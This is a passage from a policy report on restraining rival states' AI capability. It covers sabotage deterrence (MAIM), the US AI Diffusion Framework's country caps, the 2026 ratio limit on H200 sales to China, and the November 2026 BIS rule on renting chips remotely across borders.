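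Renegotiation brings back the commitment problem. A rival that foresees a ratio of 16 to 1 has more leverage in the first year than in the third, so it has a reason to act early by demanding new terms, leaving or even attacking. The treaty would fix the number of chips without stopping the shift in power that makes promises hard to believe. Each side might also keep its best methods secret, and then neither would know the real ratio.

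Some safeguards against abuse would make the cap harder to update. For example, Aarne and Petrie discuss a ratchet, under which the rules on AI chips can become looser but never stricter. This would protect states from harsh new rules but forbid the annual cuts needed to offset the cap's erosion. Limiting research on training methods would address the cause of that erosion more directly, though new methods are easier to hide than data centres.

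### Threatened sabotage instead of a treaty

States might also restrain a leader without relying on its promise to keep to a limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

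*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating sabotage, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Ideally no state would resort to any of it, because the threat alone would lead states to avoid provocative projects. The paper suggests that a situation like this may be the default. A government that saw a rival's AI as a threat to its survival would probably consider sabotage even if nobody had designed a system around it.

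The threat would limit the leader's AI capability, with or without the leader's consent. Other parts of the wider strategy help preserve a lead, such as keeping advanced chips from spreading and staying competitive with other countries.

Sabotage could support a treaty as well as replace one. In Aarne and Petrie's model, it would lower a cheater's chance of winning, P(W|D), because the victim could sabotage the cheater's project as well as join the race late. Suppose that a cheater would otherwise have an 80 percent chance of winning, but its rival could ruin the project half the time. The chance falls to 40 percent, and cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54 instead of 1.08. This calculation leaves out the harm from any war that the sabotage might start. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections, since both sides would want to avoid attacking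 by mistake.

### Could rivals tell when to strike?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a government knows it should respond to a nuclear attack, as Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. AI development has no such line, because a leader could add a few more chips and automate a little more research each month without ever taking an obviously provocative step.

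Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is at least one useful line, AI systems carrying out AI research entirely on their own, which they call intelligence recursion. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because everyone would notice if the grid failed, while a laboratory could hand over its research to AI systems without outsiders noticing.

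Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to deterrence, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that states may struggle to observe their rivals' progress. Sudden advances could also surprise states that were watching carefully. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis notes that deterrence relies on the assumption that rivals can detect a certain level of progress and stop it before anyone builds AI smarter than humans. He also thinks recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say this would take months to years. If those projections are wrong, they say, inspections could help states agree on an earlier line with a wider margin of safety.

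The scheme therefore works poorly if AI progress is very fast, because rivals won't have time to act, or if it is slow, because the leader may never get far enough ahead to justify an attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects a pace in between, which would give China time to notice and respond to an American project. He adds that China might follow American progress closely and still fail to predict what the technology would do.

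### Would the threat hold a leader back?

A threat of sabotage may deter less than it seems to. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is attacked, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid an attack.

The objection can be put in terms of the earlier test, in which a state complies when its gain from a breach is less than the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. Let g be the gain from finishing the project and k the damage from an attack beyond the loss of that gain. The threat deters the leader only if the chance that sabotage succeeds is greater than

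g ÷ (g + k)

If g is 100 and k is 10, rivals would need to succeed more than 91 percent of the time. If an attack would also destroy other things worth 100 to the leader, a 50 percent success rate would be enough. So the threat has to put more at risk than the project itself, which makes the threat more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat could be useful even if it failed to stop the project. The leader would have to spend time and money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. If it continued despite milder acts of sabotage, other states would learn how determined it was before deciding what to do next. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state expecting this response would pursue dominance whatever the consequences.

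Critics also question whether the attacks would work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that AI development is exposed today, because advanced data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily and rivals could block the chip supply chain for months or years. But blocking the supply would not affect chips already installed, and the United States has far more of those than any other country.

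They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so the case is weak evidence of how China or the United States would react to an attack on its own soil. Mazarr fears that two nuclear powers would watch each other's AI projects with near paranoia, misread what they saw and attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that danger comes from the race for superintelligence itself. They think that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it, and that without them a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja assume states can't trust a leader's intentions, without considering whether the leader could earn that trust.

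Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and assigns a probability to each. He puts a 70 percent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect that, he puts a 60 percent chance on it delaying American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance on the United States backing down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These probabilities are one researcher's judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent.

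The dispute matters for how countries build data centres. MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that its supporters might build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. Mazarr instead recommends that the United States disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, and that both countries promise not to attack each other's. He argues that nuclear peace depended on each side being able to survive a first strike and retaliate, so a system built on first strikes reverses that logic.

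His case depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. In Powell's terms, each shift in power would then be too small to make a war worthwhile. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, and they say explicitly that their strategy doesn't restrict the pace of AI progress. A leading state that followed this advice might be less likely to start or suffer a war, but its rivals would also lose one of their few means of holding it back.

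## What happened when the United States capped computing power by country?

A government can also limit other countries' AI capability by law, without trusting their promises or threatening to sabotage their projects. The United States is well placed to do so because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and US export rules still apply to those chips after they leave the country. In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, his administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which capped the computing power that most countries could buy. The Trump administration never enforced the framework, and in January 2026 it introduced a different limit, which ties the number of chips American companies may sell to China to the number they sell in the United States.

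### The country caps

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Twenty-five embargoed destinations, most notably China, could buy practically none, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). Most countries fell in between, about 120 of them according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025).

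Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP, according to the text of the framework in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The cap, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, was a single total for 2025 through 2027 and excluded chips delivered before 2025. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further licences. A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with the United States. According to a White House fact sheet, such arrangements would align the government's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones.

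Many chips didn't count towards the cap. A buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The White House expected this exemption to cover the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities and hospitals. Companies that met strict security standards could also apply to become approved operators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that approved operators' chips would have separate limits.

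| Buyer in the middle group | Limit | H100s | Counts towards the country's cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers with ordinary licences | 790 million TPP through 2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| The same, if the government signs an arrangement | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | Up to 100,000 | Yes |
| One buyer using the small-order exemption | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 a year | No |
| One approved national operator | 5.06 billion TPP in 2027 | 320,000 | No |
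| One approved global operator | 7% of the company's own AI computing power | Depends on the company | No |

A country could therefore have had more than 50,000 H100s; five national operators could together have installed 1.6 million in one country. The cap applied to buyers that Washington hadn't vetted, and it gave them a reason to submit to vetting.

To pass the vetting, a national operator had to tell BIS who its customers were, have no ties to the Chinese military and show that it didn't depend on advanced Chinese chips. It also had to be able to prove that its chips were still in the country, for example by timing how long signals took to travel between them and nearby secure servers. If the operator was from the middle group, its government needed an arrangement with the United States. Either government could cancel the arrangement, and the operator might then lose its approval.

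### Where the largest companies could put their chips

Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply to become global operators. They could then build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS set no limit on how many chips such a company could own, but it did limit where the company could put them:

- An American company had to keep at least 50 percent of its AI computing power in the United States.
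- Every global operator had to keep at least 75 percent in the United States and the 18 allies combined.
- No operator could put more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group.

An American company with one million identical chips would therefore have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them. It would have needed at least four countries to use the full allowance, because 250,000 ÷ 70,000 is about 3.6. The four-country minimum is the same for a company of any size.

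Halcyon, the invented company from earlier, has its headquarters in country A and all 200,000 of its chips in country B. If A were the United States and B were in the middle group, the rule would have let Halcyon become a global operator only if it cut its chips in B to 14,000 and moved at least 100,000 to the United States.

Real American companies probably had less to change, since most AI compute is already in the United States. The placement rule was mainly a precaution against future moves abroad. To put one more chip in a middle-group country, a company would eventually have had to put three more in the United States or an allied country.

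### Whom did the framework hold back?

The framework was a lead-preserving limit. It capped most countries' computing power without their consent but did not cap the United States. This was the reverse of the CFE Treaty's sufficiency rule, which constrained the strongest country.

It also favoured American ownership within the capped countries. If a country's own companies had used its full cap of 50,000 chips, three American global operators with a million chips each worldwide could still have added 7 percent of their totals, or 70,000 chips apiece. American companies would then have owned 81 percent of the country's 260,000 chips. The imbalance would have grown, because the country's cap was fixed while the 7 percent allowance increased with each operator's total. An operator that grew 2.5-fold each year would have had 6.25 million chips after two years and could have put 437,500 of them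 in that country, nearly nine times the cap on local companies.

A national operator, which could own up to 320,000 chips, could have reduced this imbalance, but it would have needed approval from the US government. The framework offered countries more computing power in exchange for accepting American supervision. This would have suited a government that mainly wanted good AI for its hospitals and banks far better than one that wanted independence.

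People in capped countries would still have had access to American AI, because approved operators could sell the use of their models, or rent out chips for running models, to customers abroad. The framework limited computing power by its owner and location, but largely didn't restrict access to AI, apart from a new control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models.

Nvidia would have lost sales under the framework, and American cloud companies that wanted cheap electricity or quick building permits in the Persian Gulf would have had to limit their plans. The framework therefore had opponents inside the United States as well as abroad.

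### The case for the caps

The White House argued that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites assessments by American intelligence and homeland security officials that AI may make it easier for non-experts to develop such weapons. Chips sold to a third country could also end up in China, or Chinese companies could use them in the third country.

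The other reason was American leadership. The White House wanted to keep the most advanced training in the United States and ensure "the world's AI runs on American rails". BIS added that a 2018 law describes technological leadership as a requirement of national security.

The national cap was better suited to preserving a lead than to preventing a catastrophe. To stop dangerous uses, a government needs to know who is using the chips and for what. Vetting operators served that purpose, and a national cap does much less to serve it. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* describes a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H200s as comparable to those used to train the GPT-4 generation of models. The H200 performs about as many operations per second as the H100, so the standard cap would have allowed five such clusters. The cap would have kept a country well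 behind the American companies that now run more than 100,000 chips together, but it would not have stopped that country from training a capable model.

### What the critics said

Some countries that considered themselves close allies of the United States were offended to be left off the list. It excluded 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32, including Poland and Portugal. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement, calling the EU an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. A company would also have needed American permission to move a rack of chips from Germany to Poland, even though goods move between EU countries without customs checks.

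American industry was divided. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia opposed the framework. Mondaq notes that several prominent technology companies complained that it would hold back American business without solving the security problem, while some AI companies supported it. Microsoft, which could have applied to become a global operator, argued in February 2025 that the caps would push countries towards Chinese suppliers. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that the framework would undermine American leadership in AI.

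The warning about Chinese suppliers is plausible in the long run, because a government that can't be sure of getting American chips has good reason to help a competitor grow. In the short run, China had few advanced chips to offer. Tom's Hardware describes a leaked transcript in which the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tells investors he asked the Chinese company Huawei for 200,000 chips and was allocated 16,000. He reportedly expected the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the transcript, but if it is accurate, Huawei couldn't meet demand even in China, and the caps would have expired before it had many chips to spare.

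### Why the framework never took effect

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework and would write a replacement. According to Mondaq, the Trump administration claimed that the framework would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

The timing suggests that politics mattered a great deal. Biden's officials issued the framework in their last week and left its enforcement to an administration with no stake in it. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the May announcement coincided with President Trump's trip to the Middle East, where the leaders of several American companies were seeking AI deals. The Gulf states were in the capped group, so the caps would have been awkward for a president who was encouraging investment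 there.

The administration dropped the whole system, which suggests that design was not the only problem. A few amendments could have fixed much of the design, such as adding the rest of the EU to the list of allies or raising the cap to 100,000 chips for everyone. The administration still aimed to deny advanced AI to China, and on the same day it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls.

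Still, the framework had faults that would have caused trouble under any president. Under the small-order exemption, for example, ten unrelated companies that each bought their full allowance for three years would have had about 51,000 H100s in total. That is more than the standard cap for the entire country, and none of those chips would have counted towards it. BIS had anticipated some of this and would have treated a company and its subsidiaries as one buyer. Exporters also had to notify it before shipping about 200 H100s or more. But officials would still have had to find out whether ten companies in a distant country were really independent.

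The fixed cap was another weakness, because a total chosen in January 2025 would have been far tighter by 2027 as sales of computing power grew. BIS promised to review the caps for later years, which it said it couldn't set yet because the industry and the security situation were changing. Every review would have reopened the argument over which countries deserved more.

Nobody knows how well the caps would have worked, because they were never applied to any country. The framework's fate is strong evidence that one government's caps may not survive a change of president, but only weak evidence about whether officials could have enforced them.

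The promised replacement took 18 months. BIS formally rescinded the framework in its November 2026 rule on data centres abroad, where it notes that the framework "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS described the rule as written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and takes this as a sign that the administration was also split over whether to issue it.

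Chip exports had still been restricted in the meantime. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that companies already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. Officials judging those sales could tell a suspicious buyer from an ordinary one, but they had no agreed limit on the total number of chips a country could receive.

### A ratio for sales to China

While the status of the country caps was unresolved, the Trump administration loosened the rules for China. The United States had blocked sales of H200 chips there until December 2025, when Trump agreed to allow them in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms on 15 January.

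BIS had previously refused nearly all such sales, but it would now consider each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and moved data to and from its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and the MI325X, a competing chip from the American company AMD, qualify. Exporters have to show that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test chips from each shipment. The buyer must also keep military users from accessing the chips. The new policy doesn't cover Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so a company such as Alibaba has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

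The rule also contains a ratio. For each product, the computing power exported to China and Macau can't exceed 50 percent of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. Both totals are measured in TPP. The American total runs from the product's first commercial sale to the date of the application. If E is the quantity exported and U is the American quantity, then for every product

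E ≤ 0.5 × U

If American customers have bought a million H200s, for example, Chinese customers may buy up to 500,000. This cap resembles the three-fifths limit that Japan accepted in 1922, but China never agreed to the cap.

### Does a ratio for each product limit China's total?

BIS says the conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That aim concerns each country's total, and the ratio limits the part of China's total that comes from licensed exports. If exports of each eligible product stay below half of American purchases of it, exports of all eligible products together also stay below half of American purchases of them. American customers can also buy newer chips that China can't, so licensed exports alone could never bring China close to the American total.

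But the limit, counted in chips, rises whenever a company sells more of an eligible chip in the United States. If American customers bought 400,000 units of a second eligible product, Chinese customers could buy 200,000 on top of their 500,000 H200s. The limit also never falls, because the American total is cumulative. If American companies scrapped 400,000 of their million H200s to make room for newer chips, China could still buy 500,000, which would be 83 percent of the number left in American use.

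The bigger gap is that China has other sources of computing power. Let D be everything it gets without these licences, including chips made in China, chips smuggled in and chips that fall below the export thresholds. China's total is then

E + D

and the rule limits only E. Suppose the United States has the equivalent of 8 million H100s, of which 2 million are eligible products. China may import 1 million. If it has another million from elsewhere, its total is a quarter of the American one. If D grows to 5 million while nothing else changes, China has three-quarters of the American total, although no exporter has broken the rule. The Washington treaty would have had the same defect if it had limited Japan's purchases of American battleships and ignored Japanese shipyards.

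Some of D comes from Nvidia itself. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If each card were only a fifth as powerful as an H200, the orders would provide as much computing power as more than 600,000 H200s.

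### How many chips have reached China?

The United States licensed far more chips than China let in. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the export of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs to companies linked to China, out of more than 3.4 million requested. *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (Báo Quảng Ninh, 2026), a Vietnamese newspaper article, attributes these figures to a report by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Exporters could ship all the approved chips within the 50 percent limit only if American customers had received at least 1.76 million of the same two products. Exporters must report the American figure to BIS but don't have to publish it, so outsiders can't easily check the ratio.

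By mid-May, Nvidia had not delivered any H200s under the new policy, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese companies had held back after guidance from their government, which wanted them to buy Chinese chips and reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in American ones.

The first known deliveries to mainland China came in the summer. Tom's Hardware reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. China's main economic planning agency approves every purchase and had in effect set its own quotas, while most of the chips the United States had licensed had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies reportedly used domestic chips mostly to run models and Nvidia chips to train them, which may explain why Beijing let in any H200s.

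Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November. One source told the agency that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The number that has officially entered the mainland is therefore probably in the tens of thousands, though small quantities have also arrived through middlemen.

Nvidia's revenue doesn't settle whether the estimate of 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong is right. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this family includes chips other than the H200. Even if the whole sum were for the stockpile, it would be only $4,000 a chip, which is implausibly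 low when an eight-chip server was selling for about $900,000 on China's unofficial market. Nvidia may have sold many of the chips earlier or not yet counted them as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

In the rule's first year, Beijing's restrictions seem to have held back H200 imports more than the American ratio did. This fits Waltz's idea of internal balancing, because China gave up computing power it could have had immediately so that its own chip industry would have customers. A limit meant to preserve a lead has little effect when the other side doesn't want to buy, and it can't stop that side from building a substitute.

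On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and gave no reason. Three days later, Bessent said that he didn't expect the government's policy on the H200 to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that he then returned after Trump lobbied the company to take him back. Huang has been a leading American advocate of selling advanced chips to China, so sales could resume under the existing rule if Beijing lets the chips in.

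## Do limits on chips hold when computing power is rented across borders?

A Chinese company can use American chips without importing them by renting time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore and sending its work there over a network. Lawyers call this remote access. US export rules have restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies since 2022, but for years it was unclear whether they also restricted rentals. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that restricts rentals too.

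### Why export controls missed rented chips

Export controls mostly regulate objects that cross borders, but in a rental only data crosses. The customer sends a program and its training data to a data centre abroad, the chips there run the program, and the customer downloads the result. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry to China in about 13 minutes. The chips stay where the exporter said they would be, so an inspector checking their location would not detect the rental.

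The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to treat cross-border rentals of computing power as a service outside export law. WilmerHale quotes BIS's earlier advice that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In October 2023, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule didn't expressly address whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it.

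Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly in the meantime. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. According to the article, smugglers probably took some of these chips to China, but it is unclear why a company would take that risk when it could apparently rent the chips legally.

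In guidance issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The guidance did not order legitimate data-centre operators to stop what they were doing.

### How much computing power does China rent or smuggle?

In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh takes the figures from Nikkei Asia and doesn't explain how the institute calculated them, so they are best treated as rough.

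Rented chips making up a quarter of the total means one for every three in China, and a third means one for every two. If computing power inside China doubled during 2027, rented computing power would have to triple to reach the predicted third.

Rentals also affect comparisons between countries. Epoch AI's estimate that China has about 10 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 counts chips by location, so a chip in Malaysia counts toward Malaysia's total no matter who rents it. If Chinese companies rent one chip abroad for every three in China, they can use about 13 percent of that added compute.

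Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power in China at the end of 2025, though the estimate is very uncertain. If that share still held at the end of 2026, and the Institute for Progress is right about rentals, then a quarter of the computing power available to Chinese companies would be rented abroad, a quarter would come from smuggled chips, and half would come from chips that were Chinese-made or legally imported. A count of licensed exports would miss the rented and smuggled half, as well as any Chinese-made chips.

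It can be hard to tell whether a Chinese company used smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips in another country instead of using smuggled ones.

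### The Megaspeed case

The same uncertainty surrounds Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that buys Nvidia chips. Singh writes that it is suspected of helping to divert chips to China, and that reports have not established whether Chinese users got them through illegal exports or through remote access in Southeast Asia. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal, but renting them out in Malaysia would at least have been defensible under BIS's older advice.

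Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faced criticism because his department had not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

The more serious claims about the executive remain allegations. Reports describe her as an alleged Chinese spy, and a headline on the page of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* alleges that her ties to Huang enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. At an assumed price of $35,000 a chip, that would be about 200,000 chips, nearly a third of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 chips smuggled in total through 2025. Nobody has publicly shown that the chips entered China illegally, so it would be wrong to add them to that estimate.

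The scandal put pressure on the Commerce Department to issue its long-delayed replacement for the country caps. The Korea Times reports that during the delay, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

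A significant volume is more than 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 750 H100s. That is 7.5 percent of the 10,000 chips in a cluster that Tom's Hardware compared to the ones used for the GPT-4 generation of models. A customer at the threshold would need about 13 times as long to do the same work as that cluster. But 750 H100s at their full rated speed could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit for a training run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about eight days. The threshold leaves small customers unaffected and slows the training of leading models, but it still allows a fair amount of serious AI work.

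The rule does not ban rentals above the threshold. BIS will consider each application on its merits, which Legal 500 takes to mean that the agency is open to granting licences.

Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows a licence is necessary, according to Legal 500. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes this more mildly, as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping.

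There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media apps show each user. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception applies only if the customer uses the computing power for nothing else and BIS receives certain information. This exception could be valuable to a company such as ByteDance, which runs large recommender systems but also develops language models. BIS would have to trust that the company wasn't also using the chips for its language models, or find a way to check.

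### Countries that still get special treatment

Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers diversion unusually likely in these countries. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, although such companies' shipments involve monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Commerce Department can add countries to the list later, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

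A Malaysian company that serves only Malaysian hospitals therefore needs a licence for its new chips, while an American company operating in Malaysia may not need one. This favours American owners, as Biden's country caps did. The advantage may not last, since Trump has said he won't let American companies build data centres abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is uncertain how his remarks will translate into policy.

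The United Arab Emirates gets better terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes it will grant one. Shipments need no licence if BIS has already approved the recipient and all the users by name. Legal 500 attributes these terms to changes BIS made in July 2026 and says the country's wider exemptions don't override the new control on data centres. An Emirati operator would still need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company.

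The rule also covers chip factories, making it harder for companies from certain countries to have advanced chips made abroad without American permission. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers from Israel can't qualify for one of the two trusted categories and will face immediate disruption unless they already belong to the other. A control aimed mainly at China can thus disrupt companies from friendly countries.

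### From the chip's location to the user's owner

The older controls depended mostly on where a chip went and who received it. The November rule also depends on who uses the chip later. Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 5,000 H100s to a Japanese carmaker. If the carmaker leaves and a Chinese company takes over the contract, the data centre needs a licence, even though no chip has moved and the original exporter may have had no part in the change.

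Operators can't avoid the rule by putting a middleman between themselves and the Chinese company. Katten explains that the rule covers customers that train or provide models for companies from the listed countries. If a Singaporean start-up rented 2,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Beijing, that would count as a restricted use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators may need to find out who their customers' customers are, and that their existing contracts may not entitle them to ask.

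A company also can't avoid US export rules by building covered chips into a foreign-made product, such as a server. The rules often ignore a small amount of American content in goods made abroad, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says this allowance doesn't apply to covered chips.

This approach suits remote access better than a control based on location, because Chinese companies can no longer avoid a licence by renting chips in another country. But companies can reorganise more easily than they can move a data centre. If a Chinese founder set up a company in Singapore with no parent in China, its own use of the chips might fall outside the rule. Suppliers would have to find out whether the company was really independent, and its ownership records might be incomplete.

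### One customer in four data centres

Suppose Lanhai, an invented company from Shenzhen, rents 500 H100s in each of four data centres, in Japan, Australia, Germany and Chile. Each set of chips has 7.9 million TPP (500 × 15,800), and the four sets together have 31.6 million. Whether anyone needs a licence depends on how many of the data centres are "linked", which Morrison Foerster describes as being networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

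| Connections between data centres | TPP counted together | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 million at each | No |
| Japan and Australia linked | 15.8 million for the pair, 7.9 million at each of the others | Yes, for the pair |
| All four linked | 31.6 million | Yes |

If the four data centres are separate, Lanhai can rent more than two and a half times the threshold without a licence. It could test a different training method at each site, or use each one to serve nearby customers. With 750 chips at each of 20 separate data centres, it would have 15,000 H100s, more than the GPT-4-generation cluster. Training one large model across the sites would be difficult, because chips training the same model have to exchange a lot of data. But many other tasks are easy to split between sites.

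The harder case is a customer that connects the data centres itself. Lanhai's engineers could write software that divided one job among the four sites without any contact between the operators. The sites would then work partly as a unit, but no operator could tell this from its own records. If the operators had to add up Lanhai's total, they would need to share customer information with their competitors.

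It is also unclear whether several customers at one site should be counted separately or together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre, each gets 6.3 million TPP and together they get 12.6 million. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Katten describes the threshold as applying to a company, and Morrison Foerster to companies. An operator with many small Chinese customers would need to know which reading is correct.

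Another problem is that TPP measures speed, not total work. A customer that rented 7,500 H100s for one month would get less computing done than a customer that rented 750 for a year, but only the larger, shorter rental would exceed the threshold. That might make sense if BIS is mainly worried about rapid training runs, but less so if it wants to limit the total computing power available to Chinese companies.

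### Does BIS have the authority to do this?

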